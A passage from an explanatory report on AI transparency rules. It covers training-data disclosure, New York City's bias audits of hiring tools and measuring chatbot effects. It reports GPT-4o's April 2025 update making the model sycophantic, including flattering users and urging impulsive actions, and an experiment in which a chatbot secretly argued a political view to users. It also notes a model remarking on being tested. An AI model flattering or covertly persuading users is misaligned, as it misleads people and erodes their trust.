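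| 2c: full access | The entire dataset | Whether her novel is there, which she can check herself |

California's AB 2013 requires developers only to describe their training data. From a typical summary, a novelist might learn that the company used copyrighted text and was collecting data when her book came out, but not whether the data included her book.

Membership access is the lowest level of access that would let a novelist find out whether a company trained on her book, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires it. A sample would be much less useful. If the company trained on 200,000 books and released a random 2,000 of them, her book would have a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in the sample if it had been used. If she initially thought it 50 per cent likely that the company had used her book, not finding it in the sample should lower her estimate to about 49.7 per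 cent.

Even a yes-or-no answer requires deciding what counts as the book, because the training data might contain a translation, a paraphrase, or long quotations in reviews. A simple search for strings from the book would miss a translation and might count a review. Full access would let the writer check a "no" herself, but only if the company handed over everything it had used, which is very hard to prove when nobody outside the company knows what to look for.

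It would be much simpler to ask the chatbot to recite chapter one. If it can't, she has learned very little, because a model can memorise a text without reproducing it on request. Even when researchers try to extract training data, they recover only some of it. If the chatbot does recite a passage, she has better evidence but not proof, because the passage may have come from someone else's web page. Shen and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models completed passages word for word that were not in their training data, apparently by combining fragments.

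A more technical method, called membership inference, compares the probabilities the model assigns to sentences from her novel with those it assigns to similar sentences that were not in its training data. If the probabilities for her sentences are unusually high, those sentences may have been in the training data. But quotations and copies cause the same problem here. Querying the model also can't show whether the company had a licence or asked for consent.

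In practice, authors may have to sue to find out what a model was trained on. A US court has allowed the authors suing OpenAI to inspect its training data. In November 2026, two publishers and a group of authors filed three suits alleging that the companies behind Grok had pirated their books for training (Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*). But a lawsuit doesn't guarantee a complete answer. In one copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. The judge said the likelihood that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

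Researchers are working on ways to check what a model was trained on without the developer handing over the data. An author could plant a unique, invented sentence in a text before publishing it and later test whether a model recognises it. This doesn't work for texts already published, such as a novel from 2019, and a developer might filter the sentence out. A developer could also commit cryptographically to a fingerprint of a dataset before training, then prove that the training used only that data. But fingerprints depend on exact text, so a copy of the novel with one corrected typo would have a different fingerprint.

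### Three gaps

Shen and colleagues would call the novelist's difficulty a specification gap, a mismatch between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. AB 2013's supporters hoped it would help with bias, false outputs, privacy and copyright. A person who wants to know whether a company used their personal data needs membership access, as the novelist does. An auditor needs a large random sample or the whole dataset to judge whether the data represents the population. Companies can comply fully with AB 2013 without providing either kind of access.

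They also describe an enforcement gap. AB 2013 places a duty on companies but names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty of its own. The state would probably have to use the Unfair Competition Law, as it did against OpenAI, and that law limits penalties to $2,500 per violation. EU fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce AB 2013, according to Popular AI.

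Private lawsuits are unlikely to make companies disclose more. A novelist suing under the Unfair Competition Law would have to show that she lost money because the company failed to disclose its use of copyrighted books, which is harder than showing that its use of her book harmed her. She could win a court order or her money back, but not penalties. An honest summary might help her bring a copyright claim worth far more, so the company has a good reason to stay vague.

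Food labels, a common model for AI disclosure, show how weak enforcement can be even when an agency can check claims in a laboratory. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48 per cent of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. An AI regulator would have a harder job, because it can't work out from the finished model how many data points were used to train it. It would need the data, the code that processed it, or an informant.

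Finally, Shen and colleagues identify an impact gap, which remains when companies disclose accurately but nobody acts differently as a result. Consumers may not understand a long account of data processing. Those who do understand it and object, for example, to the use of copyrighted books may find no good alternative, because developers train most large models on as much of the internet as they can collect.

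Companies can also comply in ways that defeat the purpose of disclosure. When US law required food makers to declare sesame, more products listed it, because declaring too much is less risky for a company than declaring too little. Google's statement that its training data "may include" copyrighted material similarly protects the company if the material turns out to be there, but rights holders learn almost nothing from it.

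Shen and colleagues recommend giving one agency clear responsibility, enough money and the power to impose proportionate penalties, and requiring disclosures to follow a standard format. They also recommend that disclosures be written for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret them, which seems more realistic than expecting people to study a data summary before using a chatbot.

### What training data can tell a regulator

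A good account of training data can show a regulator where to look for harm. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, gives the example of a medical imaging model trained only on patients above a certain age. Such a model may miss life-threatening symptoms in younger people. A regulator who knew about the gap could require tests on younger patients before a hospital used the model. A summary can also alert a privacy regulator to personal information in the data.

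Dataset names can be especially useful because a regulator can check them against findings about specific datasets. The brief cites, for example, a Stanford study that found child sexual abuse material in several prominent training datasets. A regulator can't make that check if a company discloses only that it used "publicly available data".

None of this predicts how the finished model will behave. Suppose that, of the 40,000 past decisions used for training in the invented housing case, 36,000 concerned city applicants and 4,000 concerned rural ones. If the developer gives every decision equal weight, the model will learn mostly from the city cases. But the developer could count each rural decision nine times, giving both groups equal influence on training. The training data would have the same sources, size and collection dates in both versions, but the two models might treat rural applicants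 quite differently.

AB 2013 might reveal the difference if the developer had copied the rural records, since that would modify the dataset. If the developer had changed the training algorithm instead, none of the transparency rules that Shen and colleagues examined would require it to disclose the change. They conclude that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. An official would have to test the agency's model to find out whether it treats rural applicants fairly.

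Defenders of AB 2013 don't claim that a summary can replace such tests. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compare the summary to an ingredient label and call transparency about training data "the floor, not the ceiling" of what customers need. A hospital or bank may need to know whether it could inherit a privacy or copyright problem from a model it is considering. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) adds that people need information about AI systems as citizens as well as consumers, because a few large companies control what the public knows about those systems.

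Even a rough summary can help rights holders. If a company stopped collecting data in 2024, an author whose book came out in 2025 can probably rule out that the book was used. If the company says it used copyrighted books and licensed none, a publisher has reason to ask questions or call a lawyer. Popular AI similarly points out that illustrators may get a dataset name and a range of dates to investigate. Researchers can use the same details to compare companies and trace shared sources.

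These benefits are real but depend on details such as a dataset's name, a closing date or a clear answer about licensing, and OpenAI's and Google's summaries include few of them. As of January 2026, California's attorney general had issued no guidance on how much detail is enough. He could tell a company that its summary is too vague, but demanding specifics might also give xAI the concrete trade-secret claim it has so far lacked.

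## New York City's published bias audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has made employers publish figures on how their hiring software treats applicants of different sexes and races. Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. It was the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial software, according to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024).

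Publishing these audits is test-result disclosure, as in SB 53, but SB 53 deals with catastrophes a model might contribute to. Most of New York's audits directly measure a societal impact, unequal selection in hiring, by counting what has already happened to job applicants.

### What employers must publish

The duty falls on the employer or employment agency that uses a tool, even though most employers lease their tools from vendors. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, but the employer must make sure one has been done.

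DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) disqualifies auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who work for the employer or the vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them.

The employer must post a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool prominently in the jobs section of its website. The summary must stay there for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. It gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, how each group did, and the number of applicants whose sex or race was unknown.

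Employers must give candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice before using a tool, and the notice must name the qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. It must also explain how to ask for a different selection process, though the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. Rejected candidates have no right under this law to the reasons for their rejection, whereas US credit law gives refused borrowers a right to reasons.

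### Selection rates and impact ratios

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool advances 40 of 100 applicants in one group and 24 of 100 in another, the second group's impact ratio is 24 per cent divided by 40 per cent, or 0.60. Auditors must calculate these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two.

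Employers in the United States often compare such ratios with the four-fifths rule, a guideline under which federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of "adverse impact". In the example, 32 applicants from the second group would have had to pass for the ratio to reach 0.80. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

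Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer could post a ratio of 0.60 and go on using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others. DCWP refers complaints about discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

A low ratio can also be due to chance. In a sample table in DCWP's rule, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

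Many tools give applicants a score and leave the employer to choose the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor calculates a "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. But few employers interview half their applicants. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, the published ratio of their scoring rates is 1.00. If the employer then interviews only the top 200, and 140 of those are men, the actual selection rates are 14 per cent for men and 6 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.43.

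### How many employers complied

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits and notices the way a job seeker would. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list made up largely of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The search turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

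The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because employers have wide discretion over whether it covers them. Under DCWP's rule, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the software's ranking the same weight as an interview needs no audit, so two companies could use identical software and only one would have to publish anything. Outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging the employer's view. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

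Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An employer that hasn't posted an audit may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit and be keeping it private. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent by email.

Employers have a good reason to hold back a bad result. A published ratio below 0.80 could help a rejected applicant's lawyer, and a discrimination case can cost much more than the city's penalties, which run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single violation. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.80. Only nine of the 386 ratios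 in the published reports were that low. This is consistent with employers mostly publishing good results, but doesn't prove that they do.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. This conflicts with the earlier finding less than it appears to, because a full audit contains 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations), and a single low ratio puts an audit in that 53 per cent even if the other 22 are high. The researchers found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, and when they wrote they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

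The New York State Comptroller then examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025. In an audit published that December, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how DCWP handled complaints and reviewed companies' compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026) reports that DCWP had flagged one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones. Employers' discretion therefore can't fully explain the law's weak results, because the city also missed potential problems that another public office could find.

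DCWP promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits. The department also has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. This autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

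As Wright and colleagues read it, Local Law 144 doesn't itself give DCWP the power to go looking for violations. Enforcement has depended on complaints. But WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If that power extends to hiring tools, the department could find out which employers use them and how much weight they give the scores.

Illinois has gone further than New York in one respect. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in a discriminatory way in employment decisions, as well as requiring them to give notice when they use it (Cunningham and Witt 2026).

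### What a posted ratio leaves out

A ratio of 0.60 doesn't explain the gap. The tool may mark people down for their names, or it may require a licence that fewer people in the second group hold. The employer may also have advertised where it reached many unqualified people from that group. Each cause would need a different remedy. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor could meet the minimum requirements with a spreadsheet of outcomes, without ever examining the tool.

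An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as Native American and Alaska Native applicants do in DCWP's sample table (41 of 2,584). The summary must still give the group's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader could work out the ratio. But Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted information for 20 per cent of ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

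Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and employers are not allowed to use software to guess. Gerchick and colleagues found missing data in 83 per cent of audits, and it can change the ratios substantially. In the earlier example, 24 of 100 applicants in one group passed. If another 20 applicants of unknown race all belonged to that group and failed, its selection rate would be 24 out of 120 and its ratio 0.50. If they all belonged to it and passed, the rate would be 44 out of 120 and the ratio 0.92. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.80 in the worst case, which they acknowledge is unlikely. The figure was 28 per cent if they assumed that the applicants with missing data resembled the others in sex and race.

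The numbers may also come largely from other companies. An employer can rely on an audit that pools several employers' data if it contributes its own data or has never used the tool. For example, the employer with the 0.60 ratio might add its 200 applicants to a pool of 1,800 from other companies, split evenly between the two groups, where 40 per cent of each group passed. The pooled figures would be 400 of 1,000 and 384 of 1,000, so the employer could post a ratio of 0.96. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies appeared to have posted results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue.

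If there is too little real data, an auditor may use test data instead, but DCWP has set no standard for test data. About 16 per cent of the reports relied on it. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so their results don't show how the tool scores applicants.

The figures don't include people who never applied. The law doesn't cover software that searches a bank of CVs or decides whom to invite to apply. An employer could use one tool to invite 900 men and 100 women and a second to pass half of each group, and the published ratio would be 1.00. The required calculations also don't cover age or disability.

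The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would get a ratio close to 1.00 if enough people applied. One commenter on the draft rule, in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, objected that nobody can evaluate bias without considering whether the scores are valid. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for the algorithm-auditing firm Eticas, likewise warn in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that equal ratios don't show that a tool is fair or that it assesses people accurately.

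Job seekers, whom the law was meant to help, get little from the reports. None of the reports Wright and colleagues read contained enough information for an applicant to decide whether to apply. Applicants also can't compare the software with human recruiters, since no law requires employers to publish how their recruiters treat each group.

### What an explanation of one rejection would add

Even a perfect explanation of why a tool rejected one applicant would usually not have revealed the disparity. Suppose the tool in the first example rejects everyone who has been out of work for more than a year, and that this rule excludes 60 of the 100 people in the first group and 76 of the 100 in the second. All 136 rejected applicants would receive the same true explanation. A woman in the second group would learn why she was rejected, but not that the rule excluded more people from her group. Somebody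 would have to count the rejections in each group to find that out, as the audit does.

The explanation would still be useful after the audit had shown a gap. An official could ask the employer whether a year out of work is relevant to the job. If it isn't, the employer could drop the rule and both groups would benefit.

An explanation could sometimes reveal discrimination that the impact ratio misses. A tool might mark down some applicants because of their surnames and favour others from the same group because of their postcodes, leaving the group's overall rate equal to everyone else's. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, checks for this kind of effect by giving an agent pairs of invented profiles that differ only in the name. If the decision changes, the name caused it. This is evidence about how the agent decides, separate from the impact ratio, which the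 test also reports.

An auditor can change a candidate's name and run the software again without access to its internals. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes using such changes to check individual decisions and send suspicious ones to a human reviewer, alongside the ratios New York requires. The method needs tuning for each employer, because a threshold for flagging decisions that worked on one dataset did poorly on another.

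### Measuring outcomes without opening the tool

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio using only a list of applicants, their groups and the tool's decisions. The arithmetic is the same for a simple points system and a large language model, and it doesn't reveal the vendor's design. The auditor also doesn't need to know which applicants would have done the job well, which employers can rarely find out about the people they reject. New York could therefore require these audits in 2023, when nobody could reliably explain why a language model produced a given output.

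Employers need a new audit every year, so the audits can in principle also detect effects that appear only after a tool is in use. But DCWP doesn't require recent data, and Gerchick and colleagues found that some 2024 audits appeared to cover the same period as the previous year's.

A common formula should also make the figures comparable between employers and vendors, but auditors have applied it inconsistently. In 54 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, at least one ratio was above 1.00, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate as the rule requires. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. The researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the reports and putting them into a common format.

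The city could fix most of this without advances in interpretability. Wright and colleagues propose extending the law to any system that reduces an applicant's data to a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result. They also suggest a minimum acceptable ratio. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and would give auditors enough access to run their own tests on it. With a register and the broader definition, an employer that used a scoring tool without an audit could no longer defend itself by saying the score was only one factor among several.

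## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and effects that appear only in use

An auditor of hiring software can count outcomes because the software either advances or rejects each applicant. A chatbot makes no such decisions to count, and its effects depend on what people do after reading its replies, so a developer's tests can give good results and still miss them. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot excessively flattering. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval.

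OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April and monitored its use over the weekend. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account published on 29 April. In a longer account published on 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

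OpenAI traced the problem to the update's training, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The training also rewarded qualities such as correctness and safety. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80 per cent of the total, the candid reply scores higher overall, by 0.82 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70. Training would then push the model towards flattery even though nobody had asked for it.

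### What the tests missed

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before release. It ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes topics such as suicide. Experienced staff also chatted with the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old one.

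The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users and later said this was "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting its automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions (Willison (2025)).

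OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before releasing the update. Its published rules for its models already discouraged the behaviour, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had become part of the release process. A simple test might have caught the problem. A tester could ask the model to judge a business plan, then ask again after claiming to have written it, and see whether the verdict improves.

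The A/B test had a different weakness. It measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like being flattered, so the results could improve as the problem got worse. If OpenAI had given a regulator all its results, the regulator would probably have been reassured too. The best evidence of the problem was a few testers' unease, which a summary of scores could easily have left out.

The public learned very little about the update before its release. OpenAI describes its safety testing in system cards for big new launches, but it had expected this update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. It later admitted that it had not explained the changes well enough in its release notes. A report could comply with SB 53 without mentioning flattery, because the risk assessments the law requires cover only catastrophic risks.

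OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let interested users try some models early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates. Outsiders can read the release notes to see whether OpenAI explains those limitations, but they can't easily check whether a tester's doubts now stop a launch.

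### How developers measure flattery now

Developers can measure flattery in fixed tests or in live use. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, part of a collection of benchmark results, lists a score of 14.5 for GPT-4o, where lower is better. Two versions of its successor, GPT-5, scored 5.2 (64 per cent lower) and 4. A companion page, Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, gives preliminary figures for the version that scored 5.2. In live use, its flattery apparently fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. In this case, the fixed test was a fairly good guide to the improvement in live use.

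A model can also be too negative. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it found markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, its term for those with an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. A developer that measured only sycophancy might count both changes as progress. Remarks about being tested were also more common in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, which makes any behavioural score harder to trust.

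Even a reliable test score doesn't measure how often a model flatters its users, because developers choose the test questions. OpenAI warns that the error rates from its 2026 tests for prohibited output don't represent average live traffic. It also runs those tests without the safeguards built into the finished product, and it notes that its test sets and graders change over time.

### From a behaviour to an effect on people

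A regulator who wants to know how many people a behaviour has harmed needs at least three quantities:

people affected = people exposed × how often the behaviour occurs × how often people respond to it

Suppose one million people ask a chatbot in one week about a quarrel with their manager. The chatbot flatters 2 per cent of them by telling them they are completely right and deserve better. Of every 1,000 people it flatters, five resign who would otherwise have stayed. That makes 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.005, or 100 resignations. If the developer then halves the rate of flattery while the number of people asking doubles, the next system card could truthfully report that the rate had halved, but there would still be 100 resignations.

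The effect can also be much larger than a calculation from averages would show. Suppose that only 100,000 of the million are upset enough to be swayed, and that 5 per cent of these would resign if flattered. Across the whole million, an average of five in 1,000 would still resign if flattered. But the upset people may have longer and more emotional conversations, so the chatbot might flatter 10 per cent of them and only about 1.1 per cent of everyone else. The overall rate of flattery is still 2 per cent, but 10,000 upset people are flattered and 500 of them resign, five times the number calculated from the averages.

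Test results help estimate how often a behaviour occurs, at least under test conditions. A training-data disclosure may suggest what to test for, since a regulator who knew that OpenAI had added thumbs-up data could have asked about flattery. An account of the model's internals could explain why the model flattered one particular user, and might help researchers predict which other prompts would lead to flattery. But even with a complete understanding of the model, a regulator could not work out how many people would be exposed to the flattery or how they would respond, because both also depend on who uses the product.

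For the April 2025 update, only the approximate number of users is public. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT that week, though not all of them used GPT-4o. OpenAI's two accounts of the update don't give the share of replies that were sycophantic or estimate what people did because of those replies.

### Signs of suicidal planning in ChatGPT conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have a conversation with explicit signs that they may be planning or intending suicide. It doesn't give the number of users, but the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts it at more than 800 million a week. At 800 million, 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million people.

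Multiplying this weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly one, because some of the same people probably return. Adding it to OpenAI's other estimates (0.07 per cent of weekly users for possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT) would count some people more than once, because some show more than one of these signs.

The estimate also depends heavily on the software that detects such conversations. Suppose 1,000 of every million users are planning suicide, and the detector finds 900 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. It will flag 1,899 people, 999 of them by mistake. A company that counted the flags would report 0.19 per cent when the true figure was 0.10 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find most of the real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as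 its methods improve. It didn't publish the detector's error rates with the figures.

Even a perfect count would show only how many people have such conversations. Many of them were presumably in distress before they opened ChatGPT. The count would be 1.2 million whether the chatbot had made them worse, helped some of them or made no difference. To find out what ChatGPT caused, researchers would need to know what happened to similar people who didn't use it, or who used a version that answered differently.

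The 1.2 million is best read as an estimate of the number of people each week for whom a bad reply could be especially dangerous. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of replies falling short of its standards in these conversations by 65 per cent, but it didn't give the rate itself. If 10 per cent of the 1.2 million had been getting a bad reply before the update, the new figure would be 3.5 per cent, or 42,000 people a week. If the old rate was 1 per cent, it would be 4,200 people.

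OpenAI's test results don't show how many of the 1.2 million people got bad replies. The new model met the company's standards in 91 per cent of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. The remaining 9 per cent can't be applied to that group to get 108,000 people, because OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go badly. Clinicians also sometimes disagree about what counts as a bad reply. When OpenAI had experts judge the same replies on mental health topics, they agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

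An A/B test already compares two groups of users, so it could in principle measure how the replies affect them. The company would have to record outcomes more important than thumbs-up ratings, such as whether users sought help or felt better a month later, and it would need their consent. Deliberately giving people at risk a worse chatbot would be indefensible. But a company that is already introducing an improvement gradually could choose at random who gets it first and compare the groups.

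### Experiments on persuasion

Researchers have measured people's responses most directly in experiments on political persuasion, where the ethical difficulties are smaller. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and were paid to research them. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

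The researchers also gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could deliver. It averaged 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters, and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached on how it beat them. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the AI's effect better than the number of accurate ones did, which suggests that false claims persuade people too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders'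 effect was no longer detectable.

All of these people had signed up for a study, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to a persuasive conversation, but not how often such conversations happen in ordinary life.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried to measure both in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a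 single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The researchers asked participants whether they supported a basic income of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, statistically indistinguishable from zero (95 per cent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader index of three questions, the covert effect was barely statistically significant and only about a tenth as large as the open one.

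Low exposure explains part of the difference. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered the subject. After five weeks, about two-thirds had not yet encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page to create more openings. Participants were also paid to have at least ten conversations a week, so exposure in ordinary use might be lower still.

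But people who did encounter the arguments didn't respond much either. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the covert effect on the index, 0.034 standard deviations, by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who received one because of the assignment. The open conversation had an effect of 0.36. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is probably less persuasive than a whole conversation about basic income. A regulator who used the effect measured in one kind of conversation to predict the effect in another could be badly wrong, even with perfect figures for exposure.

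If a company secretly gave such instructions to a chatbot used by 10 million voters, it could change 2.1 million minds based on the 21-point result, or 100,000 based on the 1-point result. The second estimate is uncertain enough that the true number could be zero or as high as 370,000. Velez and colleagues point out that even effects this small could matter in a close election.

Their comparison probably exaggerates the lasting difference between the two methods. They measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, and the decay that Hackenburg and colleagues found suggests that much of that effect would have faded within months. The covert instructions were also deliberately restrained, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive instead of just instructing it. However, the researchers chose an issue on which they expected people to be easy to persuade, and they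 would expect smaller effects on a more divisive one.

Covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so outsiders could catch it by regularly asking it the same questions and looking for a political shift in the answers. Users may notice too, since the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and was less willing to keep using it.

### Usage data

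Regulators can estimate how many people use a chatbot without relying on the company that makes it. Epoch AI, a research group, surveyed American adults in three waves and found that the share who had used Claude in the past week was 3.0 per cent, then 4.4, then 4.3. Surveys are much less useful for finding out what a chatbot told people, who may forget what it said or not notice that it flattered them. That requires analysing the conversations, which the companies hold.

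Developers can disclose usage data, meaning what people use a system for and how it behaves with them, as well as training data, test results and internals. Anthropic's regular Economic Index studies are a prominent example. The *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) draws on a continuous sample of conversations, which software sorts into categories. Personal use rose from around 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends, when more people asked for emotional support or medical advice. A regulator worried about flattery could use this to learn when people are most likely to bring a chatbot their personal problems.

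The Index contains little information about what happens after a conversation. If a user receives medical advice, for example, the log doesn't record whether they followed it or got better. Anthropic accepts that usage data "only carries so much information" and has begun surveying users and linking their answers to their activity. The roughly 9,700 people in that sample are not typical of the public. Only 12 per cent were women, and about 30 per cent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American workers. The Index also covers only Anthropic's products, and Anthropic decides what to ask.

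The most common uses of a model may not be the most important ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 sessions in which researchers used Claude most for analysing data, but scientists in a survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

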